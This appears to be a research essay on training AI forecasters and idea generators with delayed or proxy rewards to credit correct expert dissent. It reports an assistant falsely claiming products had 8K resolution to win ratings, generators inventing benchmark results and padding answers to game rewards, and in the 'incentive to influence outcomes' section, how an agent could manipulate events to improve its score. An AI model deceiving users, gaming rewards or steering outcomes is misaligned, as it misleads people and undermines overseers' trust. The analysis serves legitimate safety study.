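Most of these experiments used past events, but *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on events that have not happened yet. At eight each evening, the system selects 500 questions from 72 websites, all of which should resolve the next day. The model must search the web at least once before giving a probability, and the outcome cannot leak into the search results because it does not exist yet. At half past eight the following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the Brier rewards and updates the model. Over eight days of training, the forecasts of three small models generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

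Over five days, the system could not retrieve outcomes on schedule for an average of 35.65% of next-day questions, so it discarded them, leaving about 320 usable questions a day. Some sources publish late, and some events are postponed or cancelled. If delayed events are missing from the training data, a model may learn to underestimate how often delays happen. The model can also find prediction market prices during its searches, so it may partly learn to copy the market's forecasts.

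The delay matters because learning is sequential. A developer can ask thousands of questions at once, but the model can't improve its next forecasts until the results of the last ones arrive. The scoring-rule experiment used 200 updates. If each update had to wait for the previous round of questions to resolve, the training would take:

| Time until questions resolve | Successive updates per year | Time for 200 updates |
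|---|---|---|
| One day | 365 | 200 days |
| One month | 12 | Almost 17 years |
| Ten years | 0.1 | 2,000 years |

Starting a new batch of ten-year questions every day would only partly help. After the first decade, results would arrive daily, but they would be for forecasts from a model that was ten years out of date.

Training on past events removes the wait for outcomes. AlphaBet completed 120 updates in about 62 hours. But the events must have happened after the model's training data ends, or the model may have memorized the outcomes. For current models this leaves months of usable history, which is enough for questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days, like those in the scoring-rule experiment. Ten-year questions would need a model with a much older training cutoff.

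Questions that resolve quickly also tend not to test theories. One of FutureWorld's examples asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84 to 85°F, and another asks for the price of hogs in China. A model can answer both well by applying standard methods carefully, and neither outcome would expose a mistaken theory. A theory is usually tested only when somebody designs, funds and runs an experiment. In Marshall's ulcer trial, it was clear after ten weeks whether a patient had healed, which is soon enough to update a model five times a year in succession. But the trial ran from 1985 to 1987, and most specialists had seen no reason to hold one.

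### Rewards before the final outcome

#### Several forecasts of one event

AlphaBet gets more training from each outcome by forecasting the same event on several dates, so its 1,028 events supplied 3,965 forecasts. Each forecast uses only the news available on its date, and all forecasts for an event are scored against its outcome. Training with several dates per event gave a Brier score of 0.626, compared with 0.668 with one date (lower is better). Early forecasts improved most. The score fell by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the event and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

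Asking the same question on several dates suits a reward for dissent, because being right early is worth more than being right late. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 20% chance, then 50%, then 90%, while a model predicts 70% each time. If the event happens, the model's Brier score is better than the crowd's by 0.55 on the first date and 0.16 on the second, but worse by 0.08 on the third. A developer who asked only on the last date would conclude that the model was worse than the crowd.

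The method does not shorten the wait for the outcome, though. Forecasts of the same event are also all scored against one outcome, which depends partly on luck, so a model learns less from four forecasts of one election than from forecasts of four elections.

#### Market prices as a substitute

A market price is available long before the outcome. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, consider training on the price at the time of the question, a later price, or the outcome. They argue for using prices because a single outcome is a very noisy label. If a rocket launch has a 60% chance of success, the outcome labels it 100% or 0%, while a reasonable market price will be much closer to 60%. They recommend relying more on prices for events with few similar examples and more on outcomes for events with many.

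They also warn that a model trained only on prices will struggle to outperform the market. Rewarding a model for matching the current price is another approval reward, because the model scores best by agreeing with the traders. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier compromise that has a milder form of the same fault. It accepts any forecast up to 15 points from the price in the direction of the outcome. If the price is 60% and the event happens, forecasts from 60% to 75% count as correct, so a justified forecast of 95% would be marked wrong.

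A later price is more useful because it includes news that arrived after the forecast. If it has moved close to 0 or 100%, and such prices have usually been right, it is nearly as good as an outcome. But scoring against a later price, like reselling Hanson's coupons, rewards predicting what traders will come to believe. Suppose experts give a theory a 10% chance now and 12% next year, and evidence proves it right 30 years later. Against next year's figure, a forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.46 and a forecast of 10% gets almost none. Against the truth, the penalties are 0.04 and 0.81. Interim prices therefore work best in fields where opinion follows evidence quickly and dissenters need the least help.

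#### Simulated hindsight

Another substitute is to simulate the consequences of an answer before asking anyone to rate it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. In the ordinary version, a simulated customer rated the assistant immediately after the conversation. As training went on, the ratings rose but the purchases got worse. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant claimed that two models had it when none did. In the hindsight version, the customer gave a rating only after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. The assistant trained this way admitted that the shop had no 8K television.

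The researchers then tried both assistants on 200 people. Immediately after the conversation, the ratings were almost equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the ordinary assistant and 3.69 for the hindsight assistant. After buyers learned what they had bought, the ordinary assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight assistant's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the ordinary assistant and 23% with the hindsight assistant.

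This is good evidence that immediate approval can teach a model to mislead people, and that looking a short way ahead can prevent it. Looking ahead would help less with scientific dissent, because the simulator may not have the right answer. A product list shows whether a television has 8K resolution, but Marshall's contemporaries had no such reference for the cause of ulcers. A simulator built from the medical textbooks of 1983 would probably have shown the ulcers coming back after antibiotics, so the simulated patients would have rated Marshall poorly even with hindsight.

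### The incentive to influence outcomes

An AI whose reward depends on future events could gain by changing them. Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions among the risks of AI forecasting. Under the Brier score, for example, a forecaster who honestly gives an event a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.24. An agent that can cause or prevent the event can make the outcome certain and reduce the penalty to zero.

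Rewarding improvement on the experts strengthens this incentive, because the AI can gain the most by causing an outcome they thought unlikely. In the earlier example, where the experts forecast 90% and the AI 60%, an honest report gained 0.09 on average. If the AI can make the claim fail, it can forecast 0% and gain 0.81. Longer horizons add to the danger, since they give an agent more time to act and make it harder for people to trace an outcome back to its actions.

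One response is to reward only what an overseer approves of now, as in a proposal called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). The overseer judges whether each step looks like a good idea, given its likely long-term effects, but what happens later never changes the reward for that step. An AI trained this way gains nothing from a long plan whose purpose the overseer doesn't understand, even if the plan would succeed.

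The drawback is that the overseer's mistakes affect the reward again, as they do in any training on approval. An overseer who approved tests of unlikely ideas when the tests needed few resources would partly offset this, but the AI would still depend on the overseer's tolerance for dissent.

The simplest reply from supporters of outcome rewards is that most of the experiments used events that were over before training began. *Future-as-Label* used outcomes recorded in advance, so nothing the model wrote could alter them, and training never rewarded it for influencing events. But none of these experiments tested how such a model would behave later if it had access to email or money while a forecast was still open.

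Live training can use forecasters with no power to act. FutureWorld's models can only search the web and state a probability, and searching cannot change an outcome such as the temperature in Dallas. Forecasts could still influence what a company announces or whether a politician makes a visit, if the people involved read them. To reduce this risk, a developer can choose questions that the model could not plausibly affect and keep its forecasts secret until the outcomes are known.

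One version of AlphaBet keeps a notebook from one forecast date to the next, but the reward for a later forecast is never passed back to the notes that helped produce it. Ye and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the notebook brought no benefit, and they propose passing that credit back in future work. One safety reason to leave it out is that it would also reward early actions that make later events easier to predict. Leaving it out made little difference here, since the version with the notebook scored 0.630 and the version without it scored 0.626.

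Simulated hindsight also avoids the problem. Liang and colleagues generate the consequences from a model of the world that does not depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant cannot increase its reward by manipulating those consequences, although it can still learn the simulator's errors.

Sealing forecasts has its own drawback, which is that people can't act on the warnings in them. Suppose an AI instead publishes a forecast that a drug has an 80% chance of proving harmful, against the view of most specialists, and the manufacturer withdraws the drug. The harm never appears, so the AI receives a penalty of 0.64 for what may have been its most valuable dissent. The developer could publish most forecasts, keep a random sample sealed, and train only on the sample. This would be acceptable for forecasts of the weather or hog prices, but few people would agree to seal a warning about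 a drug.

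## Training and testing on past reversals of expert opinion

Developers can train a model on old scientific disputes whose outcomes are already known, rewarding it within seconds for a dissenting view that took its first supporters decades to establish. Questions about the future are harder to use because few that test a theory can be settled by tomorrow, and waiting ten years for an answer is too slow for training.

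The developer picks a past dispute, gives the model only evidence available when most experts were still wrong, and asks how likely the dissenting claim is to be right. Suppose specialists in 1983 gave a bacterial cause of ulcers a 5% chance, and a model limited to that year's evidence gives it 30%. The experts' Brier penalty is 0.90 and the model's is 0.49, so the model immediately receives a reward of about 0.41. A model limited to the geological evidence available in 1915 could receive a reward in the same way for its forecast on Wegener's theory of continental drift.

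The 5% in this example is a guess, because nobody polled the specialists in 1983. Anyone estimating such a number today knows the specialists were wrong and may exaggerate how sure they were, which would inflate the reward for dissent. A bigger problem is leakage, because every modern model was trained on text about the ulcer bacterium.

### Recall that looks like judgment

The easiest remedy is to tell a modern model to answer as if it were 1983. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using models of past periods to study human psychology, warns that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. A model can easily avoid mentioning *Helicobacter pylori*, but it is much harder for it to avoid being influenced by the thousands of pages it has read in which doctors treat ulcers with antibiotics.

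Another remedy is to disguise the dispute. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small test of this kind on a publicly downloadable OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. In each case, the model saw two rival explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing description. Three of the five cases were real, and the researchers constructed the other two. The first real case set dark energy against "grey dust" as the reason distant exploding stars look faint. The second set relativity against Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. The third concerned quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an orderly pattern that never repeats. The chemist Linus Pauling had argued that they were ordinary crystals grown together.

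The model attempted each case 12 times under each of three conditions. In the first, it saw the real names. In the second, the researchers replaced every name but kept the statistics on how well each theory fitted the data. In the third, they removed the statistics too. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Case | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
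| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model appeared to judge theories well when the names were shown, but it did no better than chance when they were hidden. The researchers conclude that on these five cases it behaved as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging the theories.

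Relativity was the exception because a model can recognise the theory from the factor (1 − v²)^(−1/2), whatever letters stand for the quantities. Without the relativity trials, the score with hidden names falls to 17 out of 48, or 35%.

The sample is small, with only five disputes and one fairly small model. The model attempted each dispute 12 times, but attempts at the same dispute are not independent. If all 60 trials were independent, guessing would produce a score at least as far from 50% as the observed 87% about five times in a billion, so that figure overstates the strength of the evidence.

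The constructed cases also complicate the conclusion. Their outcomes appear in no history book, yet hiding the names cut the score on them from 83% to 25%. A reader who sees the word "dust" knows that it can block light, and loses that information if the word is replaced with "entity B". The researchers note that changing names is known to affect models' accuracy even on school arithmetic. Hiding the names therefore probably removed some legitimate information as well as preventing recall.

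The test still exposes a danger in training. If a developer rewards right answers about named disputes, a model can earn most of the reward by remembering which side was right. Training will strengthen that habit, which would not help with disputes that are still open. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues propose restating landmark discoveries as puzzles without their field's terminology, so that a model has to work out the solution. The relativity result suggests that they would need to disguise the equations as well.

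### Models trained only on old text

A more thorough method is to train a model only on text that does not contain the answer. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The cutoff is the end of 1930 because US copyright has expired on works up to that date.

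Training on old text produces a weaker model than training on modern text. The researchers trained a twin of talkie, with the same design and amount of computing, on modern web pages. The twin did better on standard tests, though leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor scanning may explain some of the remaining gap. In controlled experiments, models trained on conventionally scanned text reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70%. Newer scanning software that uses AI makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts into the old pages.

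Later knowledge still got into talkie's training data. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book whose 1960 edition has a new preface. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but talkie still learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet when asked whether a second world war was coming, it replied that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". A model can evidently have some later knowledge and still answer a direct question much as someone in 1930 might have. A reply that shows no later knowledge is therefore poor evidence that the outcome of a dispute has not leaked.

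Modern influence also entered talkie through the training that turned it into a conversation partner. The first examples came from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, later graded its answers. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this made talkie behave less like a product of its time. A modern grader could do more damage if it were used to reward dissent, because its training data shows which theories turned out to be right, and it might give higher scores to arguments for them.

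Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) guarded against this more strictly in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from Harvard Library's scanned books. When they taught it to follow instructions, they used only answers whose words appeared in an old source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

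They then asked several models about 1,744 historical events. A strict pass required the right year and some correct information that wasn't already in the question, while a relaxed pass didn't require the year. GPT-1900, in the table below, is a smaller model by the independent researcher Michael Hla.

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, relaxed |
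|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The last column measures leakage. TypewriterLM recalled something about only 7 of the 1,168 events after its cutoff, or 0.6%. But it also failed to recall about 80% of the events before its cutoff, so failing to recall an event does not show that the event was missing from its training text. If it recalls leaked events as readily as events before the cutoff, about 3% of later events leaked (0.6/20.3). The true share is probably higher, because a leaked event is likely to appear in fewer documents and so be harder to recall.

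Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the same fault. The library's main date for a journal or other series can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass as a work from before 1913. This is a problem for anyone studying scientific disputes, because scientists conduct them in journals.

Rewards also leak later findings to the model, and filtering the training text can't prevent this. If a model trained on text up to 1930 is rewarded for supporting continental drift, the reward teaches it that the continents moved. A few hundred such rewards teach it a good deal of later science. The developer would have to use each dispute only once, and test the model on disputes whose answers can't be inferred from the earlier ones.

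So far nobody seems to have used these models to judge scientific disputes. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from *The New York Times* were to talkie. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They also gave models trained on text from before 1931 a few example programs in Python, which dates from 1991, and asked for new ones. The models solved only tasks that needed a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. This took a little more than copying, but far less than overturning a scientific theory would.

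### A moving Earth without Copernicus

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026) tested whether a model trained on no text about Copernicus would dissent from the old consensus by suggesting that the Earth moves.

De Bernardis trained a very small model, with 110 million parameters, on 2,851 general works from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. He excluded books on astronomy and science, then removed passages that mentioned topics like Galileo or the Earth's orbit. He trained a second version further on astronomy from before Copernicus, including Ptolemy's *Almagest* and Aristotle's *On the Heavens*. Each version completed 1,680 sentences, with openings such as "The planets are sometimes seen to move contrary to their former progress". Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the completions.

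A clear statement that the Earth moves appeared in 4.2% of answers from the version trained without astronomy and 3.3% of answers from the version trained on Ptolemy. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The judge rated about 94% of the answers as only partly coherent. In one, "the whole earth moves on its axis" follows a muddled remark about Saturn and the constellation Leo.

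These were lucky fragments, not arguments. The model that had studied the planets contradicted the ancient view no more often than the model that had not, so the dissent did not come from detecting a weakness in Ptolemy's theory. Some of it may not have been original, because the general works included fairly recent books and keyword filters miss indirect hints of the modern view. A system that rewarded any sentence mentioning a moving Earth would have rewarded this noise. A developer would need to require a probability, or an explanation that accounts for some observation, before giving any reward.

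De Bernardis then further trained a modern model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same old astronomy. It became much more likely to explain the heavens using celestial spheres and epicycles, the small circles on which Ptolemy placed the planets. It also put the Earth at the centre more often, but mainly because it used the old style more often. Among answers in a given style, the share that favoured each view of the cosmos stayed fairly stable. Like an instruction to pretend, further training on old books seems to change a modern model's style more than the knowledge stored in it.

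### General relativity from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the most famous proposal for testing a model on past science. He suggested training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He said an AI that managed this would count as artificial general intelligence.

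No one appears to have run this exact test. Levine and colleagues raise the question but do not try it. The nearest attempt used an earlier cutoff and gave the model more help. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a person in a lift that later helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without capturing how the phenomena were related.

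This failure is weak evidence about what larger models could do. Hla's related model *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers. Einstein and many of the physicists he was answering wrote in German, so an English-only model lacks much of the discussion it is supposed to continue. Levine and colleagues plan to add other languages and estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text. They think this would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far weaker than the systems that refuted ETH.

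Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models are limited by the kinds of reasoning they can do, not by their size. Induction draws general rules from many observations, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein had too few observations to infer general relativity by induction, and he could not deduce its starting assumptions because they were the premises. In Zahavy's view, a language model could do the later mathematics but has no way to propose those assumptions by abduction.

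The October proofs do not refute Zahavy's argument, because people had already stated the problems that the models solved. But the argument rests on one historical case, and the only attempts to test it have used small models. Experiments have not yet shown whether a large model could make such a leap from old text.

Rediscovering general relativity would also be a poor training task. It is a single case, and an AI that has to invent a theory from scratch will almost always score zero, which gives training nothing to reinforce. An AI can learn more easily from choosing between existing theories, which is also closer to what most dissenters do. Marshall, for example, needed to see that the evidence for an unpopular explanation of ulcers was better than his colleagues thought.

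### Hindsight selection

Even a model with no leaked knowledge of how disputes ended would learn the wrong lesson from badly chosen ones. A developer who collects old disputes will quickly find reversals such as those over ulcers, continental drift and quasicrystals, but will have to search for the far more numerous expert claims that survived a challenge. This is hindsight selection, in which knowing how disputes ended affects which ones enter the training set.

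Suppose 5% of expert claims are eventually overturned, but overturned claims make up half of the training set. A model that can't tell the cases apart gets its best average score in training by giving every claim a 50% chance of being wrong. On ordinary claims, its expected Brier penalty is then

0.05 × 0.5² + 0.95 × 0.5² = 0.25

If it had reported the true rate of 5%, the penalty would have been

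0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475

The damage is just as clear when the reward is for improving on the experts. Suppose the experts put the chance of being wrong at 5% for every claim. In the training set, the model that always outputs 50% beats them by an average of 0.2025 per claim. On ordinary claims, it does worse than they do by the same amount. The developer would see excellent results until the model was used on ordinary claims.

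A model can learn to recognise real signs of a weak consensus and still overestimate the chance that the experts are wrong. Suppose 80% of the training cases with those signs were overturned, which gives odds of 4 to 1. The starting odds were even in the training set but are 1 to 19 among ordinary claims, so the developer must divide by 19. That gives odds of 4 to 19, or a chance of about 17%. For an even chance that the experts are wrong, the model's training estimate would have to reach 95%.

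A developer who knows the true rate can make this correction after training, or can instead count each surviving claim 19 times as heavily as each overturned one during training. Weights that depend on the outcome normally distort a model's outputs, but here they undo the distortion caused by the selection.

Neither correction helps if the overturned claims in the set are unusual in other ways. In the best-known reversals, a stubborn outsider faced a hostile profession and was proved right. If nobody ever disputed the surviving claims in the set, the model will learn that stubborn outsiders are right. The set must therefore include claims that survived determined opposition, such as the claim that HIV causes AIDS. The hidden-name test would have the same weakness if it were used for training. The less conventional theory won in all three of its real cases, so a model that always chose the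 less conventional theory would have scored 100% on them.

### How often the experts are overturned

Correcting for hindsight selection requires measuring how often claims are reversed in a sample that also includes the claims that survived. One of the best-known counts comes from medicine. *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, reviewed the original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested a practice doctors already used. Of these, 146 (40%) contradicted the practice, 138 (38%) supported it, and 79 were inconclusive.

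The 40% figure covers only practices that somebody thought worth testing and whose tests appeared in one prominent journal, so it does not mean that 40% of medicine is wrong. Researchers rarely pay for a large trial of something nobody doubts, and editors of a leading journal may prefer surprising results. The figure also concerns what doctors do, not why diseases occur. A treatment based on a correct theory can still fail if the dose is too low or the side effects cancel the benefit.

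The right rate therefore depends on the job. An AI that advises a health service on which established treatments to put through a trial will see cases that resemble those in the medical study, so 40% is a reasonable starting point. An AI that reviews every statement in a medical textbook will see a different mix of cases. If 5% of those statements are wrong and it gives each a 40% chance of being wrong, its average penalty is 0.17, more than three times the 0.0475 it would get by giving each a 5% chance. The replication rates in psychology need the same caution, because they describe individual published results.

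A developer could build a fairer training set by starting from old claims rather than from known reversals. They could draw several hundred statements at random from a 1960 textbook, and only then look up what became of each. The sample would include claims that survived in their true proportion, along with dull claims that no historian has written about. Most of the claims would probably be right, so the developer would need a large sample to find enough reversals for training.

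Many of the statements would have no clear verdict, because nobody has retested them since 1960. Leaving them out would raise the apparent rate of reversal, since people are more likely to retest what they doubt. Counting them as correct would mean trusting today's experts, some of whose beliefs will also turn out to be wrong.

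## Rewarding research ideas for later citations or results

Finding out how hundreds of old disputes ended is slow, but citation counts already exist for millions of papers, and they reflect how other scientists later used each one. Several groups have therefore trained models to recognise, and then to propose, research that others will cite.

### Training on citation counts

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, first made 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million posted up to 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had far more citations. Without this matching, a model could do well at picking the more cited paper just by preferring older papers and larger fields.

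They then trained a model called Scientific Judge to pick which paper in each pair was cited more, given the titles, abstracts and dates. The model reasons in writing before it chooses, and gets a reward of 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one.

Finally, they used a small version of Scientific Judge to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair of ideas and rewards each idea by the share of its comparisons it wins. The reward takes seconds to compute, although it is based on citations that took years to accumulate.

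The table gives the results for the most accurate judge, which has 30 billion parameters. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the same paper when the researchers swapped the papers' order.

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as the training papers | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
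| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without special training, so the judge's lead over it is too small to mean much. The benefit of the training is clearer, since it remained at 8 to 12 percentage points both when the papers in a pair were linked to the same academic and when they covered very similar topics.

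The evidence for the idea generator is weaker. Three other AI models chose its ideas over the untrained version's for 81.5% of 200 papers. But when Tong and colleagues trained the generator against a judge not trained on citations, it still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't depend on citation data. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the win rates measure only the three models' choices.

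Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that comparing papers with different aims may teach a judge to favour popular topics or impressive wording. They had a language model extract the goal and main idea, but not the results, from about 100,000 computer science papers. They then sorted the papers into five levels by average citations per year, from less than one every three years to 40 or more a year. Their reward model predicts a paper's level from its goal and idea. It predicted the exact level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5, and was within one level 90.6% of the time.

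When this reward model is used to train an idea generator, the competing ideas all address the same goal, so none gains from the goal being fashionable. After training, a majority of three AI evaluators judged 51.66% of the generator's ideas impactful relative to the idea in the real paper, up from 30.66%. The evaluators ranked the trained generator first every time, but GPT-5.1 approved 19.9% of its ideas while GPT-4.1 approved 81.8%.

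One successful idea was a method for detecting fake faces shown to a recognition system. The generator's description claimed record performance on two benchmark datasets, although the method existed only in that description. Kale and colleagues had tried to keep results out of the ideas taken from human papers. A developer would need to remove invented results from the AI's ideas too, or the generator may learn to invent them to earn more reward.

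### Whether citations credit correct dissent

Citations measure attention, and every citation counts the same whether a scientist cites a paper to build on it, to criticise it, or because everyone else in the field does. Under a reward based on citations, every rebuttal that cited Duesberg's 1987 article on HIV would have raised its score, and a correct dissent that specialists ignored would have scored zero.

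Even when citations express approval, much of that approval comes from the specialists whom the dissenter contradicts. The reward may therefore arrive only after those specialists change their minds. The best measurements of this delay come from studies of novel research.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tracked 15 years of citations to 661,643 articles published in 2001. They searched each article's references for pairs of journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs with little in common. They called articles that scored in the top 1% of their field highly novel.

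These papers were riskier, but over 15 years they received on average about 16% more citations than comparable papers with no new combinations. Their odds of being among the most cited 1% of their field were 57% higher, which raises a chance of about 1% to about 1.6%. Their odds of being in the least cited tenth were also 15% higher.

When the researchers counted only the first one or two years of citations, highly novel papers were less likely than conventional ones to be in the top 1%. From the fourth year on, they were more likely. One novel paper from 2004 described a way to image brain tissue by repeatedly shaving off a thin slice inside an electron microscope. It helped revive efforts to map the brain's connections, but it did not reach the top 1% of biology papers until 2012.

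Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being among the most cited in other fields, but in their own field they were less likely to be among the most cited for the first seven years and had no significant advantage even after 15. A developer could therefore give extra weight to citations from outside the dissenter's field, though outsiders may be slower to notice a mistake.

This evidence bears on dissent only indirectly, because a paper can combine unfamiliar sources without contradicting anybody. The same is true of most "sleeping beauties", papers that attract little notice for years and then many citations. Pacific Standard's *The Sleeping Beauties of Science* describes a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson that won acclaim only in 2002. *Delayed Recognition* lists conflict with existing theory among the proposed causes of such delays, but also information overload and poor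 communication by authors.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying sleeping beauties in science*, examined 22 million papers and found no clear line between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and no way to predict when interest would revive. Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *The occurrence of ‘Sleeping Beauty’ publications in medical research*, report that a neglected medical paper's chance of revival falls rapidly over time. Rewards based on later citations may therefore never reach some good papers.

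Both citation-trained judges learned partly from papers too young to show late success. The 2025 papers in the test by Tong and colleagues had been out for less than two years, when novel work tends to lag in citations. Dividing citations by a paper's age, as Kale and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem. A paper might get one citation a year for ten years and then 40 a year. After two years, its average of one a year would put it in the second-lowest of the five levels. After 16 years, its average of 15.6 would put it in the second-highest. A developer could train only on papers at least 15 years old, but the judge would then learn nothing about what made newer research succeed.

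### Rewards for measured results

An unpopular idea can earn credit as soon as an experiment supports it. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of methods for language tasks using results from leaderboards, which are public tables that rank methods by their scores on a standard test. Their model takes the goal of the test and descriptions of two methods, with the results removed, and predicts which method scored higher.

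After training, a model with 8 billion parameters was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A prediction again counted only if it was correct with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. But the training and test methods came from the same years, so the model did not have to anticipate a later generation of methods. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Those pairs were also harder, because the researchers had not selected them for clear differences in score. On another group's collection of 1,750 pairs, a version trained to explain its choices scored 67.5%, so some of the skill carries over.

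The written explanations were less impressive. One version stopped giving reasons but was still rewarded for using the right format. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences. Another sometimes preferred an idea because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. On the easiest pairs, most versions did better when the newer method had won. Newer methods usually win on leaderboards, so favouring them raises average accuracy, but it would count against a dissenter who was right to defend an older method.

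Benchmark results do not depend on whether specialists liked the idea, and neither did the replications that settled Hanson-style markets. To credit dissent specifically, a developer would also have to record which method specialists expected to win. Benchmarks cover only questions with an agreed test, and a high score does not show that the inventor is right about why the method works.

#### Credit for explanations

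*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring the explanation itself. A forecaster predicts the result of a planned experiment twice, once from a description of the experiment and once with the explanation added. The explanation's credit is how much it reduces the forecaster's error.

Marshall's ulcer trial shows how this could reward a dissenter. The healing rate was 31 percentage points higher among patients who were clear of the bacteria. Suppose a forecaster who thought the bacteria harmless first predicted no difference, then predicted 20 points after reading Marshall's explanation. The error would fall from 31 points to 11, so the explanation would earn 20 points of credit, whatever gastroenterologists thought of it.

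Ning and colleagues tested AI-written explanations on 336 experiments, each a change to a machine-learning model. In 72 of these, the model predicted the toxicity of molecules, and the forecaster had to estimate how much the change would alter the model's score on a scale from 0 to 1. Any sensible-sounding text might improve a forecast, so the team also gave the forecaster an explanation written for a different case.

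| What the forecaster read | Average error | Average gap between two forecasts of the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.0206 | 0.0100 |
| Description and matching explanation | 0.0204 | 0.0036 |
| Description and borrowed explanation | 0.0202 | 0.0041 |

The explanations made repeated forecasts agree much more closely but hardly changed their accuracy, so a developer who took agreement as a sign of understanding would have rewarded them for little or no gain in accuracy. The borrowed explanation came from another run of the same experiment, which may be why it did as well as the matching one. When a different forecaster read the same explanations, its average error rose from 0.0182 to 0.0202. Across all the experiments, the researchers could not confirm that the AI's explanations deserved any credit.

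The method can detect a useful explanation, though. In 40 additional cases, the researchers supplied a mechanism they knew was at work, and the forecaster's error fell by 2.60 percentage points. The disappointing results therefore reflect the quality of the explanations more than the scoring.

The credit also depends on who makes the forecast. A forecaster convinced that bacteria cannot live in the stomach would ignore Marshall's explanation, so Marshall would earn nothing even after the trial proved him right. A developer could reduce this risk by using several forecasters with different views.

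### How a learned judge brings the old bias back

Real citations and experimental results take time, so developers train generators against a model that predicts them. This model can score a new idea only by features it shares with past successes and failures. Kale and colleagues describe their method as favouring ideas that resemble "historically impactful scientific directions". If specialists used to neglect a certain kind of claim, the model learns to score it low, and the generator learns not to propose it.

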